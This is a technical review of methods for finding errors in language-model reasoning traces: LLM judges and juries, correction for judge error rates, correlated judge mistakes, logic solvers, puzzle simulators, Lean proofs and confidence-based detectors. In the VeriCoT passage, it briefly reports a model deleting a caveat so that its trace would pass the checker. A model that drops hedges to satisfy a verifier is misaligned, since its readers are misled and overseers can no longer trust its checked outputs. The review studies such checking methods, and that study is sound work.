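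These researchers' review of the benchmark also found wrong reference answers that nobody had planted. If a model makes the same mistake as the answer key, the judge is in the same position as in the first version. An easy remedy is to run the judge without the reference answer and report its results separately for solutions with right and wrong answers.

### From flags to an error rate

All eight judges read the same solutions, 45% of which contained an error, and they flagged between 23% and 95% of them as faulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro's flag rate of 44.7% was close to the true rate only because it missed about 25 faulty solutions and wrongly flagged about 23 sound ones, which nearly canceled out. Fable 5 judged more solutions correctly, although its flag rate of 35% was further from the true rate. It missed about 29 faulty solutions but wrongly flagged only about 5 sound ones.

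The correction for an imperfect classifier applies to judges as well. Subtract the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divide by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, this gives

(0.350 − 0.039) / 0.687 ≈ 0.45 and (0.945 − 0.922) / 0.050 ≈ 0.46.

Both corrected rates equal the true rate because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same solutions as the flags. On new solutions, the correction magnifies random variation in the flag rate. It divides by 0.050 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which multiplies the variation by 20, and by 0.687 for Fable 5, which multiplies it by about 1.5. One more flagged solution out of 237 would raise the corrected error rate by more than 8 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and by 0.6 points for Fable 5.

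The sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, and their noise goes through the same division. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that combines all three sources of uncertainty. For a new batch of 237 solutions with the same flag rates, the 95% margin for Fable 5 is about 11 points either way, giving a range of roughly 34% to 56%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash the margin is about 82 points, which covers every possible error rate. Matching Fable 5's margin would take more than 50 times as many labeled solutions and more than 50 times as many new ones. The formula treats the solutions as independent, but each question has three solutions, so the real margins are probably wider.

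More data would not fix a sensitivity or specificity that is wrong for the new solutions. If DeepSeek V4 Flash's specificity were two points higher on the new solutions than in the test, the corrected rate would be about 22 points too low. For Fable 5, the same difference would make the corrected rate less than 2 points too low.

Far larger discrepancies occur in practice. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to biology questions by two small models. For one of the judges, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Correcting a biology comparison with one shared set of error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The judges marked answers rather than reasoning, but models can differ in at least as many ways in their traces.

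In the physics results, the average judge caught 62% of all faulty solutions but only 52% of those with a correct answer. Applying the 62% rate to a model that almost always answers correctly would therefore underestimate how often its reasoning contains an error.

### A jury of models

Several judges might catch errors that one would miss. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system from Amazon. In the first stage, several models independently read the problem, the numbered trace and the final response. For each defect it finds, a model lists the steps involved, what went wrong, a quotation as evidence, and a severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal). To discourage vague complaints, the prompt requires each model to score every item for specificity and drop any that could apply to another problem.

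The second stage combines these lists into one, through either consolidation or deliberation. Consolidation, which takes less compute, gives all the lists to one more model, which checks every item against the trace, merges duplicates and adds anything the others missed. In deliberation, a moderator model picks a juror to speak and tells it which disagreement to address, and the juror rereads the trace and defends, concedes or raises a point. This continues until a full round adds nothing new. The moderator never sees the problem or the trace, so that it can't act as an extra juror while also choosing who speaks. A defect enters the final list if a majority of jurors endorsed it, or if one juror raised it and nobody objected.

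The researchers tested the system on Hard2Verify, the competition solutions that experts labeled step by step for Pandit and colleagues. Each score below is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and specificity over steps.

| Jury | Best single member | Majority vote | All flags pooled | Deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five strong models, including GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
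| Five small or medium open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, three times | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, three times | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

Using several copies of a model as judges barely improved GPT-5.4's score but helped weaker models a great deal. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored higher than a single Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7, at about a sixth of the cost. The three copies cost 6 cents per solution, much less than the 2.5 hours of expert time needed for each set of human labels.

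Majority voting did badly because jurors seldom flag exactly the same step, so a strict majority discards most of the correct flags. Pooling every flag got most of the benefit without any discussion. Deliberation beat pooling in four of the six juries tested and lost in the other two. Most of the gain comes from having several jurors check the trace independently, although the system's name suggests that the models reason their way to agreement.

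Longer traces were much harder to judge. On DeltaBench, the three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5, about the same as GPT-5.4 alone (61.8). They caught 64% of the sections that annotators had marked as wrong or useless, but also flagged about 40% of the others. Because bad sections are a small minority in these traces, only 17% of the flags were right. The benchmark's own scoring ignores flags after the last annotated section and gives a higher average precision of 44%.

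### Defects on right and wrong answers

Wang, Singh and colleagues then used a jury of four open models to study the reasoning of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. The model attempted each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, 64 times, and answered correctly in 1,536 of the 1,920 traces. The jury reported an average of 0.99 defects per trace in those with correct answers, 0.17 of them fatal, and 4.86 per trace in the 384 with wrong answers, 2.31 of them fatal.

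The average of 0.99 defects per correct trace comes from about a third of those traces. The jury found something more serious than "neutral" in 505 of the 1,536, and those averaged about three defects each. The jury also counted defects that aren't necessarily false statements, such as solutions that break off unfinished (254 of the 3,384 defects), incomplete case analysis (130) and abandoning a promising approach (85).

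More seriously, nobody checked these defects by hand, and the researchers say they are the jury's judgments, not ground truth. If the jury wrongly flagged a third of all sound traces, it would have produced the figure of 505 even if none of the traces contained a real error. That rate is plausible because these traces averaged about 154 steps, compared with 9 for the solutions in Hard2Verify, so the jury had many more chances to raise a false alarm. The jury's sensitivity and specificity on AIME traces are unknown, so the correction formula can't be applied.

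The fivefold gap between right and wrong answers is limited evidence that the jury detects real defects, because two other things could widen it. The jury never saw the reference answers, but it did see each final response, and models good enough to serve on it can probably solve many AIME problems themselves. A juror that judges an answer wrong may then search harder for defects, as the physics judges did. Traces that ran out of space before reaching an answer would also widen the gap, because the jury reports the missing ending as a defect.

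A follow-up experiment offers better evidence that at least some of the defects were real. Nemotron retried all 877 flagged problems, of which it had originally got 57.6% right. It got 71.2% right when shown only which steps the jury had flagged, and 76.2% when also shown the jury's explanations and severity ratings. Part of the improvement over 57.6% may come from having a second try, and some of the explanations gave the corrected value outright, but the five-point gain from the added material suggests that the explanations contained useful information. The results give little evidence about the defects flagged in the 505 traces whose answers were already right.

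### Errors that judges share

Pooling only helps with errors that at least one juror catches, and in the Hard2Verify results the jurors tended to miss the same ones. The three copies of gpt-oss-120b caught 52%, 54% and 55% of the faulty steps. If their misses had been independent, all three would have missed the same faulty step about 10% of the time (0.48 × 0.46 × 0.45), but they did so 26% of the time.

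Different models also made correlated errors, as three copies of one model might be expected to. The five small and medium models came from different developers, but together they missed 21.5% of the faulty steps, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent. The five strong models missed 11.6%, compared with an expected 0.5%. Some of these steps may contain errors too subtle for any current model, and others may have been mislabeled by humans. Either way, adding a sixth similar model would not recover many of them.

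Studies of judges on other tasks point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly judges' errors correlate when they choose the better of two responses. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. That makes the three of them worth about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, built from five open models, had a correlation of only 0.21 and were worth about 3.5. Better judges make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain tend to be the same ones.

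*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern when models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct labels. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, so the judges' unanimous answer is occasionally a minority reading rather than an error.

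Discussion can remove a false alarm if at least one juror recognizes it, and it can alert the other jurors to an error that only one of them found. If all the jurors miss an error or raise the same false alarm, discussion won't correct them. For example, if every model on a jury believed that Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize was in chemistry, they would all pass step 2. Measuring how often jurors share a mistake requires evidence from outside the jury, such as human labels, a source or a calculation.

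Newer models are certainly better judges than most of Yeadon and colleagues' panel, but tests of them on natural errors often use another model as the standard. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located errors in traces that had ended in a wrong answer, without seeing the right one. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the locations and confirmed 42. That is far better than the physics judges did at naming a step, though the tasks differ, since here any genuine error counted, not only the first. The check covered only locations GPT-6 Astra had flagged, so it can't show how many errors the model missed. Because both models come from the same developer, some of the 42 confirmations may also be shared mistakes.

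## Checking calculations and deductions by running them

Step 4 of the Curie trace would be false even if every judge on a jury accepted it, and a short program can show this in four stages:

1. It finds the expression in the text, "1911 minus 1867 is 46".
2. It translates the left-hand side into code, `1911 - 1867`.
3. It runs the code and gets 44.
4. It compares 44 with the trace's 46 and marks the step false.

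Computers subtract whole numbers perfectly, so any mistake will come from finding or translating the expression. Both are easy here, but step 6 ("after her birthday, so she was 44") is harder. The program needs Curie's date of birth from step 1, the year from step 3 and the day of the ceremony from step 6, and it has to count her age in completed years. It also doesn't check the dates themselves, which would require a search. If step 1 had given her year of birth as 1868, the program would have confirmed an age of 43.

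Calculation errors made up only about 15% of the errors that annotators found in DeltaBench's mathematics traces, so researchers have also tried to check whole solutions and deductions by running them.

### Traces that a program can audit

One approach avoids translation by having the model write in a form a program can read. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write each step in a Python-like format with a name, inputs and outputs. They tested it on medical calculations, where the model reads a patient's notes and applies either a formula or a list of scoring rules.

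These traces look like code but cannot be run, because no program implements a step such as "get data". Software can still load the steps into a table and query them. If a trace lists three rules but evaluates only two, counting the steps reveals the omission, even when the final answer is right.

One of the audits ran the arithmetic, and 49% of the formula traces failed. But the answers were right in 84% of the traces that failed and 83% of those that passed. The audit required exact equality, so it would reject "70 / 1.75² = 22.86" because the full value is 22.857142... Much of the 49% is therefore probably rounding, which makes the figure a poor estimate of how often the model miscalculated. Allowing a margin of error would help, but it has to suit the problem. A 5% margin would accept the 46 in the Curie trace, which is 4.5% above 44.

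Failures on the rule-based problems were more closely associated with wrong final answers. The model added up the rule scores incorrectly in 20.3% of traces, and 26% of those traces ended in the right answer, compared with 48% of the others.

Passing the audits is weaker evidence. When Leng and colleagues prompted an ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B to use the same format, it failed each of the six reported audits on fewer than 5% of the rule-based traces. It laid out the steps properly, but 69% of its answers were wrong because it made mistakes in carrying them out.

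The researchers also tried flagging traces with an unusual sequence of step names. On formula problems, their own model was right in about 72% of the least typical third of traces and 95% of the most typical third. For Claude Sonnet 3.5 on rule-based problems, the typical traces were less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. An unusual sequence may be a reason to check a trace more closely, but it doesn't show that the trace is wrong.

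### Puzzles with exact rules

In a puzzle with complete rules, a program can test an entire solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four such puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper's claims about the limits of reasoning models are dated, but its checking method is still useful.

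The researchers extracted every distinct solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces, including those the model later abandoned, and ran each one in a simulator. They recorded each solution's position in the trace, whether it was correct and which move failed first. For example, suppose a solution to a two-disk puzzle starts by moving the small disk to the second peg and then the large disk to the same peg. The simulator rejects the second move, so no annotator or judge has to locate the error.

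A simulator's results can still mislead if the puzzle is badly chosen. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) warns that automatic evaluation can fail to detect unsolvable puzzles. Every proposed solution to such a puzzle fails, so a model would score zero however well it reasoned. The comment recommends confirming that a solution exists before testing models.

Simulating complete solutions also leaves the sentences between them unchecked. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, went further and checked individual claims. They analyzed traces from three open models on Tents, a puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees in a grid, and numbers at the edges give the count for each row and column. Their pipeline works as follows:

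1. Pattern-matching software finds claims with a standard wording, such as that a certain cell holds a tent, and GPT-5.2 fills in missing details. GPT-5.2 also makes a separate list without the patterns.
2. The pipeline merges the two lists, and a model discards claims that the nearby text does not support.
3. For each claim, GPT-5-mini reads the trace up to that point and names the puzzle rule and the earlier claims that produced it. If it finds no such rule, the claim counts as simply stated.
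4. A program compares each claim with the puzzle's clues and solution.

The program does not count an assumption as an error if the trace explicitly shows that the assumption leads to a contradiction. This avoids penalizing proofs by contradiction.

Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of the reconstructed rule applications by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. Most of the others had left out a premise, and the researchers counted a single omission as a failure. They also extracted claims from the same trace three times and measured the overlap, which is the number of claims two lists share divided by the number of distinct claims across both. The average overlap was between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on which model had written the trace. Two lists of 25 claims that share 22 have an overlap of 0.79. The extraction is therefore fairly repeatable, but it could still miss the same claim every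 time, and the researchers report no hand check of the claims themselves.

On average, 90% of the checked claims were true in traces that solved the puzzle and 78% in those that failed, although the second figure comes from only ten traces. The program compares each placement with the finished solution, so it counts a correct placement as true even if nothing in the trace justified it. Detecting such invalid inferences depends on the reconstructed rules, which no program verifies and which were fully correct only three-quarters of the time.

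### Testing whether a step follows

VeriCoT (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon Web Services and the University of Pennsylvania, tests the inferences themselves. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate each step of a trace into a logical formula. A solver, a program that determines what a set of formulas implies, then compares the new formula with those already accepted. The step passes if the accepted formulas imply the new one and fails if they contradict it. Otherwise, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, a supplied document or common sense, and the solver tries again.

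In the researchers' example, Charlie was born in 2005 and the trace concludes that he is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive this from the year of birth alone, so the model adds a premise:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

A person's age in any year is at most that year minus their year of birth. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows.

A step can fail in three ways. It is "contradictory" if it conflicts with what came before, "ungrounded" if the system cannot find premises that imply it, and "untranslatable" if the model cannot turn it into a formula. The labels depend on how the model words a premise. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the trace had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". With the premise above, it would not find one, because a 12-year-old satisfies both limits, and the step would be ungrounded instead. A contradiction would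 also require a lower limit, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

VeriCoT can catch false statements that do not affect the answer. One question gave invented facts about animals, including that the mouse eats the tiger and the rabbit eats the dog. The reasoning trace described the first as the only eating relationship. VeriCoT flagged this step, even though the trace reached the right answer.

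Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter (invented facts and rules like these), BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and SARA (questions about American tax law). A trace passed only if every step passed. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Test set | Traces that passed | Right answers among passing traces | Right answers among failing traces |
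| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, passing VeriCoT's check is a good sign that the answer is right. On BioASQ it makes little difference, and since only about 86 traces passed, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. These comparisons use final answers. The paper does not compare VeriCoT's verdicts with human labels for each step, so the method's sensitivity and specificity for false steps are unknown. Most traces with right answers failed on BioASQ and SARA, and the figures don't show how many of those failures came from real flaws in the reasoning and how many from mistakes by VeriCoT.

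### Errors that translation hides or adds

When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for missing premises, only 3.3% of traces passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly every pass therefore depended on premises that a language model had supplied.

Adding premises can make an invalid inference valid. If the Curie trace left out her birthday, its inference would be invalid, but VeriCoT might add the premise that her birthday came before the ceremony, and the step would pass. This helps someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is defensible, but it would leave the original error out of an error count. VeriCoT lists the premises it adds, so a careful reader could notice the change.

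The added premise might also be false. The solver checks only whether a conclusion follows from its premises, so if the model supplied as background knowledge that Curie's 1903 prize was in chemistry, the solver would approve step 2. To guard against bad premises, Feng and colleagues had a language model judge them. It rejected 4% to 13% of the premises that VeriCoT had attributed to the supplied text, and 7% to 16% of those attributed to common sense. This check has the same weaknesses as other uses of language-model judges, including the chance that the judge makes the same factual error as the model that supplied the premise.

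Translation can also make a true statement look false. Before Berdoz and colleagues' pipeline extracts claims, a model decides whether the trace numbers the grid's rows and columns from 0 or 1. If the model is wrong, the program looks up the wrong cell for every placement, and many true claims will appear false. An evaluator can catch such mistakes by storing each translation next to the original sentence and having a person compare a sample of the pairs.

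### How much of a trace can be run

In the Curie trace, a program could check four of the nine claims: the two subtractions, the order of the birthday and the ceremony, and the final age. The search pipeline that Gekhman and colleagues built would drop those four and look up the other five. Together, the two methods would cover all nine claims, but a trace with more opinions or interpretation would contain many claims that neither could check.

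None of these studies gives a clear figure for the share of steps that a program could translate. Shojaee and colleagues tested only proposed solutions and do not report what share of the text these solutions accounted for. Leng and colleagues' model writes every step in the required format, but the arithmetic audit covers only one kind of step. Berdoz and colleagues come closest, reporting that on average fewer than 15% of extracted claims could not be checked because they depended on the state of the grid at that moment ("there is already a 4 in column 5"). That figure leaves out anything the extractor did not recognize as a claim, and the researchers had to define the kinds of claim separately for each puzzle.

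Feng and colleagues chart the share of untranslatable traces without giving numbers, but they report that ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. If that was true on each test set, untranslatable steps caused at most half of the failures, which is at most 27% of all traces on ProofWriter, 37% on BioASQ and 42% on SARA. The share of steps that were untranslatable would be lower, because one failed step is enough to fail a trace.

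The logic that VeriCoT uses cannot express some ordinary sentences. In one SARA trace, the system could not translate a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", because the logic cannot represent possibility. When the researchers reported the failure to the model, it deleted the remark, and the revised trace passed. This raised the pass rate without correcting any false statement. Developers who reward models for passing could end up training them to leave out caveats.

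### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians have taken this approach furthest. Hales explained in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check every step.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

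- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third grounds deal with mistranslation, because people examined the one statement that mattered and software confirmed that the proof was about that statement. False premises are not a concern either, because the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, as Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. VeriCoT, by contrast, accepts new premises as it goes.

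Valid Lean code can give false reassurance if nobody checks which theorem it states. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could conclude that a computer had checked the main result.

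Checking a formal proof does not check the informal reasoning that accompanies it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean proof passed every check, and also offers a 265-page draft explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical language. The draft still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. These gaps cast no doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof is complete, but Lean has checked neither the draft nor the traces that Claude wrote while searching for the proof. Those traces could contain many wrong calculations and abandoned ideas, and the final proof would still be correct.

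## Detectors that use the model's own signals

Some detectors look for signs that the model was unsure of what it wrote, rather than comparing the trace with something outside it, as calculators, search engines and judges do. They rely on the assumption that models are usually less confident in their mistakes than in their correct statements. These detectors can cover topics on which no good source exists, but they have trouble catching errors that a model makes with high confidence.

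### Where the signs come from

A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write a different trace each time it answers a question. Sampling methods compare these attempts. If a model answered the Curie question six times and gave 44 five times and 46 once, the odd one out would be suspect. To measure the disagreement, a detector can group answers that mean the same thing and calculate their entropy,

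H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Six matching answers have an entropy of 0, and a split of five to one has an entropy of 0.45. Researchers call this semantic entropy.

Token probabilities require only one attempt. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity summarizes how improbable the *n* tokens it chose were:

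PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)).

Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to a text's tokens, and it equals 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact. For example, a model might split its probability between "She won" and "Curie received" but assign nearly all of it to a single date. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that output probability and entropy alone were no better than guessing at separating true from false claims in long answers.

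The third source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the hidden states whether a piece of text is false. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues) found that a simple probe on a single long answer performed about as well as methods that need many samples. Probes require access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for closed models.

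Most of the studies below report AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. On the scale used here, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the threshold for flagging an item, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice.

### RACE: comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

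A model can reach the same answer in several attempts for incompatible reasons. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, asked a small reasoning model for the home city of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers were New York, but in the traces it variously named Smith Barney, Procter & Gamble and Ogilvy as the company or its parent. A detector that compared only the answers would have rated the model as fairly confident.

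Their detector, RACE, works as follows:

1. The model answers once in its default way, always taking the most probable token, and then five more times with randomness.
2. A second, smaller model condenses each trace to the few steps needed to reach its answer.
3. RACE calculates four signals from the traces and answers.
4. It adds the signals with equal weight. A higher total means that the default answer is more likely to be wrong.

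The four signals are:

- **Reasoning consistency.** A classifier estimates how likely each step of the default trace is to contradict the other traces. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
- **Answer uncertainty.** This is a version of semantic entropy called SINdex, which also takes into account how similar the answers within each group are.
- **Reasoning-answer alignment.** RACE measures how predictable the other five answers are to a model that has just read the default trace.
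- **Internal coherence.** This is the share of names and other entities in the full trace that the condensed version leaves out. Wang, Su and colleagues treat a high share as a sign of speculation.

RACE was tested on four sets of factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labeled each default answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, but the reasoning steps were not labeled. The table gives the average AUC over seven reasoning models, or six for token entropy.

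| Detector | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token entropy of the answer | 54 | 55 | 55 | 67 |
| Contradictions between uncondensed traces | 60 | 61 | 60 | 55 |
| Disagreement between answers (SINdex) | 76 | 82 | 70 | 77 |
| RACE | 79 | 86 | 76 | 80 |

RACE outperformed SINdex, one of its own components, by about 3 to 5 points. Comparing uncondensed traces worked badly, probably because long traces contain many guesses and abandoned ideas that contradict one another even when the final answer is right. Among the four signals, reasoning consistency did best alone, with an AUC of 75 to 80 on HotpotQA. Internal coherence alone scored 51 to 57. Generating and scoring the extra samples took about 50% longer than generating a single answer.

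Wang, Su and colleagues write that RACE can detect hallucinations even when the final answer appears correct. Their experiment can't show that RACE finds errors in the reasoning behind answers that are correct, because the labels count every correct answer as free of hallucination. RACE would probably also miss the false chemistry claim in the Curie trace, because the condensing model would likely drop step 2 before RACE compared anything.

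The condensing model also receives the answer and selects steps that lead to it. Two condensed traces with different answers will therefore tend to contradict each other, at least at the end. Some of what RACE measures as inconsistent reasoning may be disagreement about the answer.

The choice of labels can change such scores considerably. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Progress* that some established detectors' performance fell by up to 45.9% when the labels followed human judgment instead of ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference. Labels from a model judge, like RACE's, don't depend on word overlap, but they include the judge's mistakes.

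### What reasoning does to these signals

Token entropy did little better than chance on three of the four question sets above. One likely reason is that the detector measured entropy on the final answer, after the model had finished reasoning. Once a trace contains "so she was 44", the answer "44" is almost certain to follow, however uncertain the model's predictions were ten lines earlier.

Cheng, Su and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. The RACE experiments partly support it. In them, Wang, Su and colleagues ran an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with and without an instruction to think step by step. SelfCheckGPT, in the last two columns, checks whether the other samples contradict the default answer.

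| Questions | Token entropy, direct | Token entropy, step by step | SelfCheckGPT, direct | SelfCheckGPT, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 73.9 | 72.4 | 57.0 | 72.0 |
| TriviaQA | 79.8 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 86.6 |
| NQ-Open | 65.6 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
| SQuAD | 80.8 | 76.1 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

With step-by-step reasoning, token entropy became less useful and SelfCheckGPT more useful on all four sets. The comparison is imperfect because the model gets different questions wrong under the two prompts. Still, the results suggest that reasoning weakens some signals and not others, so a detector validated on direct answers needs to be retested before use on a reasoning model.

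### Mistakes that the model makes every time

Suppose a model wrongly learned that Curie's 1903 prize was in chemistry, and writes "chemistry" in 90% of its traces and "physics" in 10%. The entropy is 0.33. It would also be 0.33 if the model had learned the correct field and the percentages were reversed, because the formula uses only the share of traces that give each answer. If the model wrote "chemistry" every time, the entropy would be 0, the same as if it always wrote "physics".

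Taking more samples does not help, since it only measures the split more precisely. A detector that compares one trace with the others will even flag the true statement if that trace is one of the 10% that give "physics", because most of the others will contradict it.

Agreement tests are therefore better at finding slips, such as the 46 in the Curie trace, than at finding false beliefs. Token probabilities have the same limitation, because a model that firmly associates 1903 with chemistry will give that word a high probability. Activations are more promising when a trace misstates a fact that the model gets right if asked separately, since the correct information is stored somewhere in the model. If the model has learned only the false version, its activations may look the same as they do for a true statement.

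Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, concluded that existing detectors are less reliable than researchers had assumed, especially in complex, multi-step reasoning. They wrote questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols, where they could check every claim. The model got a fact wrong on its own in 439 questions, and in 484 it accepted false statements they had put in the question. The best detection method reached 78.95% accuracy but took days of computing, while the alternatives had AUCs below 55.

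These results come from an unusually hard test. To study reproducible errors, Lu, Liu and colleagues kept only examples on which several generations largely agreed. This selects mistakes the model makes consistently, which agreement tests miss. The detectors would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of errors.

When the model got a fact wrong by itself, its trace contained an average of 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 when it answered correctly. The faulty traces were longer, but hedging was also more frequent in them, at about 26 hedges per 1,000 tokens compared with 16. A model can thus give the same wrong answer every time and still hedge in its trace. However, hedging may only show that a question is hard, and it doesn't identify the false statement.

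### The Reasoning Score

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for signs of error inside the model. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026 with "Mechanistic" added to the start of its title, but the figures below come from the 2025 version.

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a prediction of the next token. Researchers can apply the same final conversion to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The Reasoning Score measures how much the predictions of several late layers differ from the final one. For step *k*,

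Rₖ = average over tokens and layers of JSD(q_final, q_layer),

where *q* is a layer's set of probabilities for the next token. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

For example, suppose the final layer gives "chemistry" a probability of 0.9 and "physics" 0.1. A late layer that gave them 0.85 and 0.15 would have a divergence of about 0.003, because the prediction had almost settled. A layer that gave them 0.5 each would have a divergence of about 0.1. (These numbers are only for illustration, and real scores are much smaller.)

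Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as deep reasoning and a low one as shallow pattern-matching. To test this, they inserted irrelevant remarks into school mathematics problems and had GPT-4o identify the steps where the remarks had misled the reasoning model. Those steps had lower scores than the others, which somewhat supports the interpretation. But the score measures only how much the late layers change the prediction, which could happen for other reasons.

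A low score does not by itself mark a step as false. Sun and colleagues link errors to three patterns across the whole trace:

- The scores vary a lot in the first half of the trace. The measure is their standard deviation divided by their mean.
- Steps in the last quarter attend strongly to earlier steps with unusually low or high scores.
- Steps with higher scores also have higher perplexity. Normally the relationship runs the other way.

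Their detector, RHD, adds up these three measures and the average score, with weights chosen separately for each model and subject.

For the test, Sun and colleagues built ReTruthQA, a set of 329 questions in mathematics, science and multi-step factual reasoning. They labeled a trace as hallucinated if, from some step onward, more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations ended in a wrong answer. They wanted errors convincing enough to mislead a reader, so they had GPT-4o-mini remove traces with obviously illogical reasoning and two people check borderline cases under a time limit. The labels apply to whole traces and depend mainly on the answers, so the Curie trace, which has the correct answer of 44, would probably count as truthful.

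These are the AUCs on traces by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the smaller of the two models they tested:

| Detector | Mathematics | Science | Multi-step facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RHD | 79.8 | 65.3 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 75.1 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| EigenScore, which also uses internal states | 75.4 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
| Perplexity | 70.3 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| Length of the trace | 53.5 | 55.1 | 58.2 |

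RHD did best on mathematics and multi-step facts, and GPT-4o did best on science. The differences are small given the size of the test. Mathematics had only 57 questions, each with one hallucinated and one truthful trace, so the margin of error on RHD's score of 79.8 is roughly 8 points either way.

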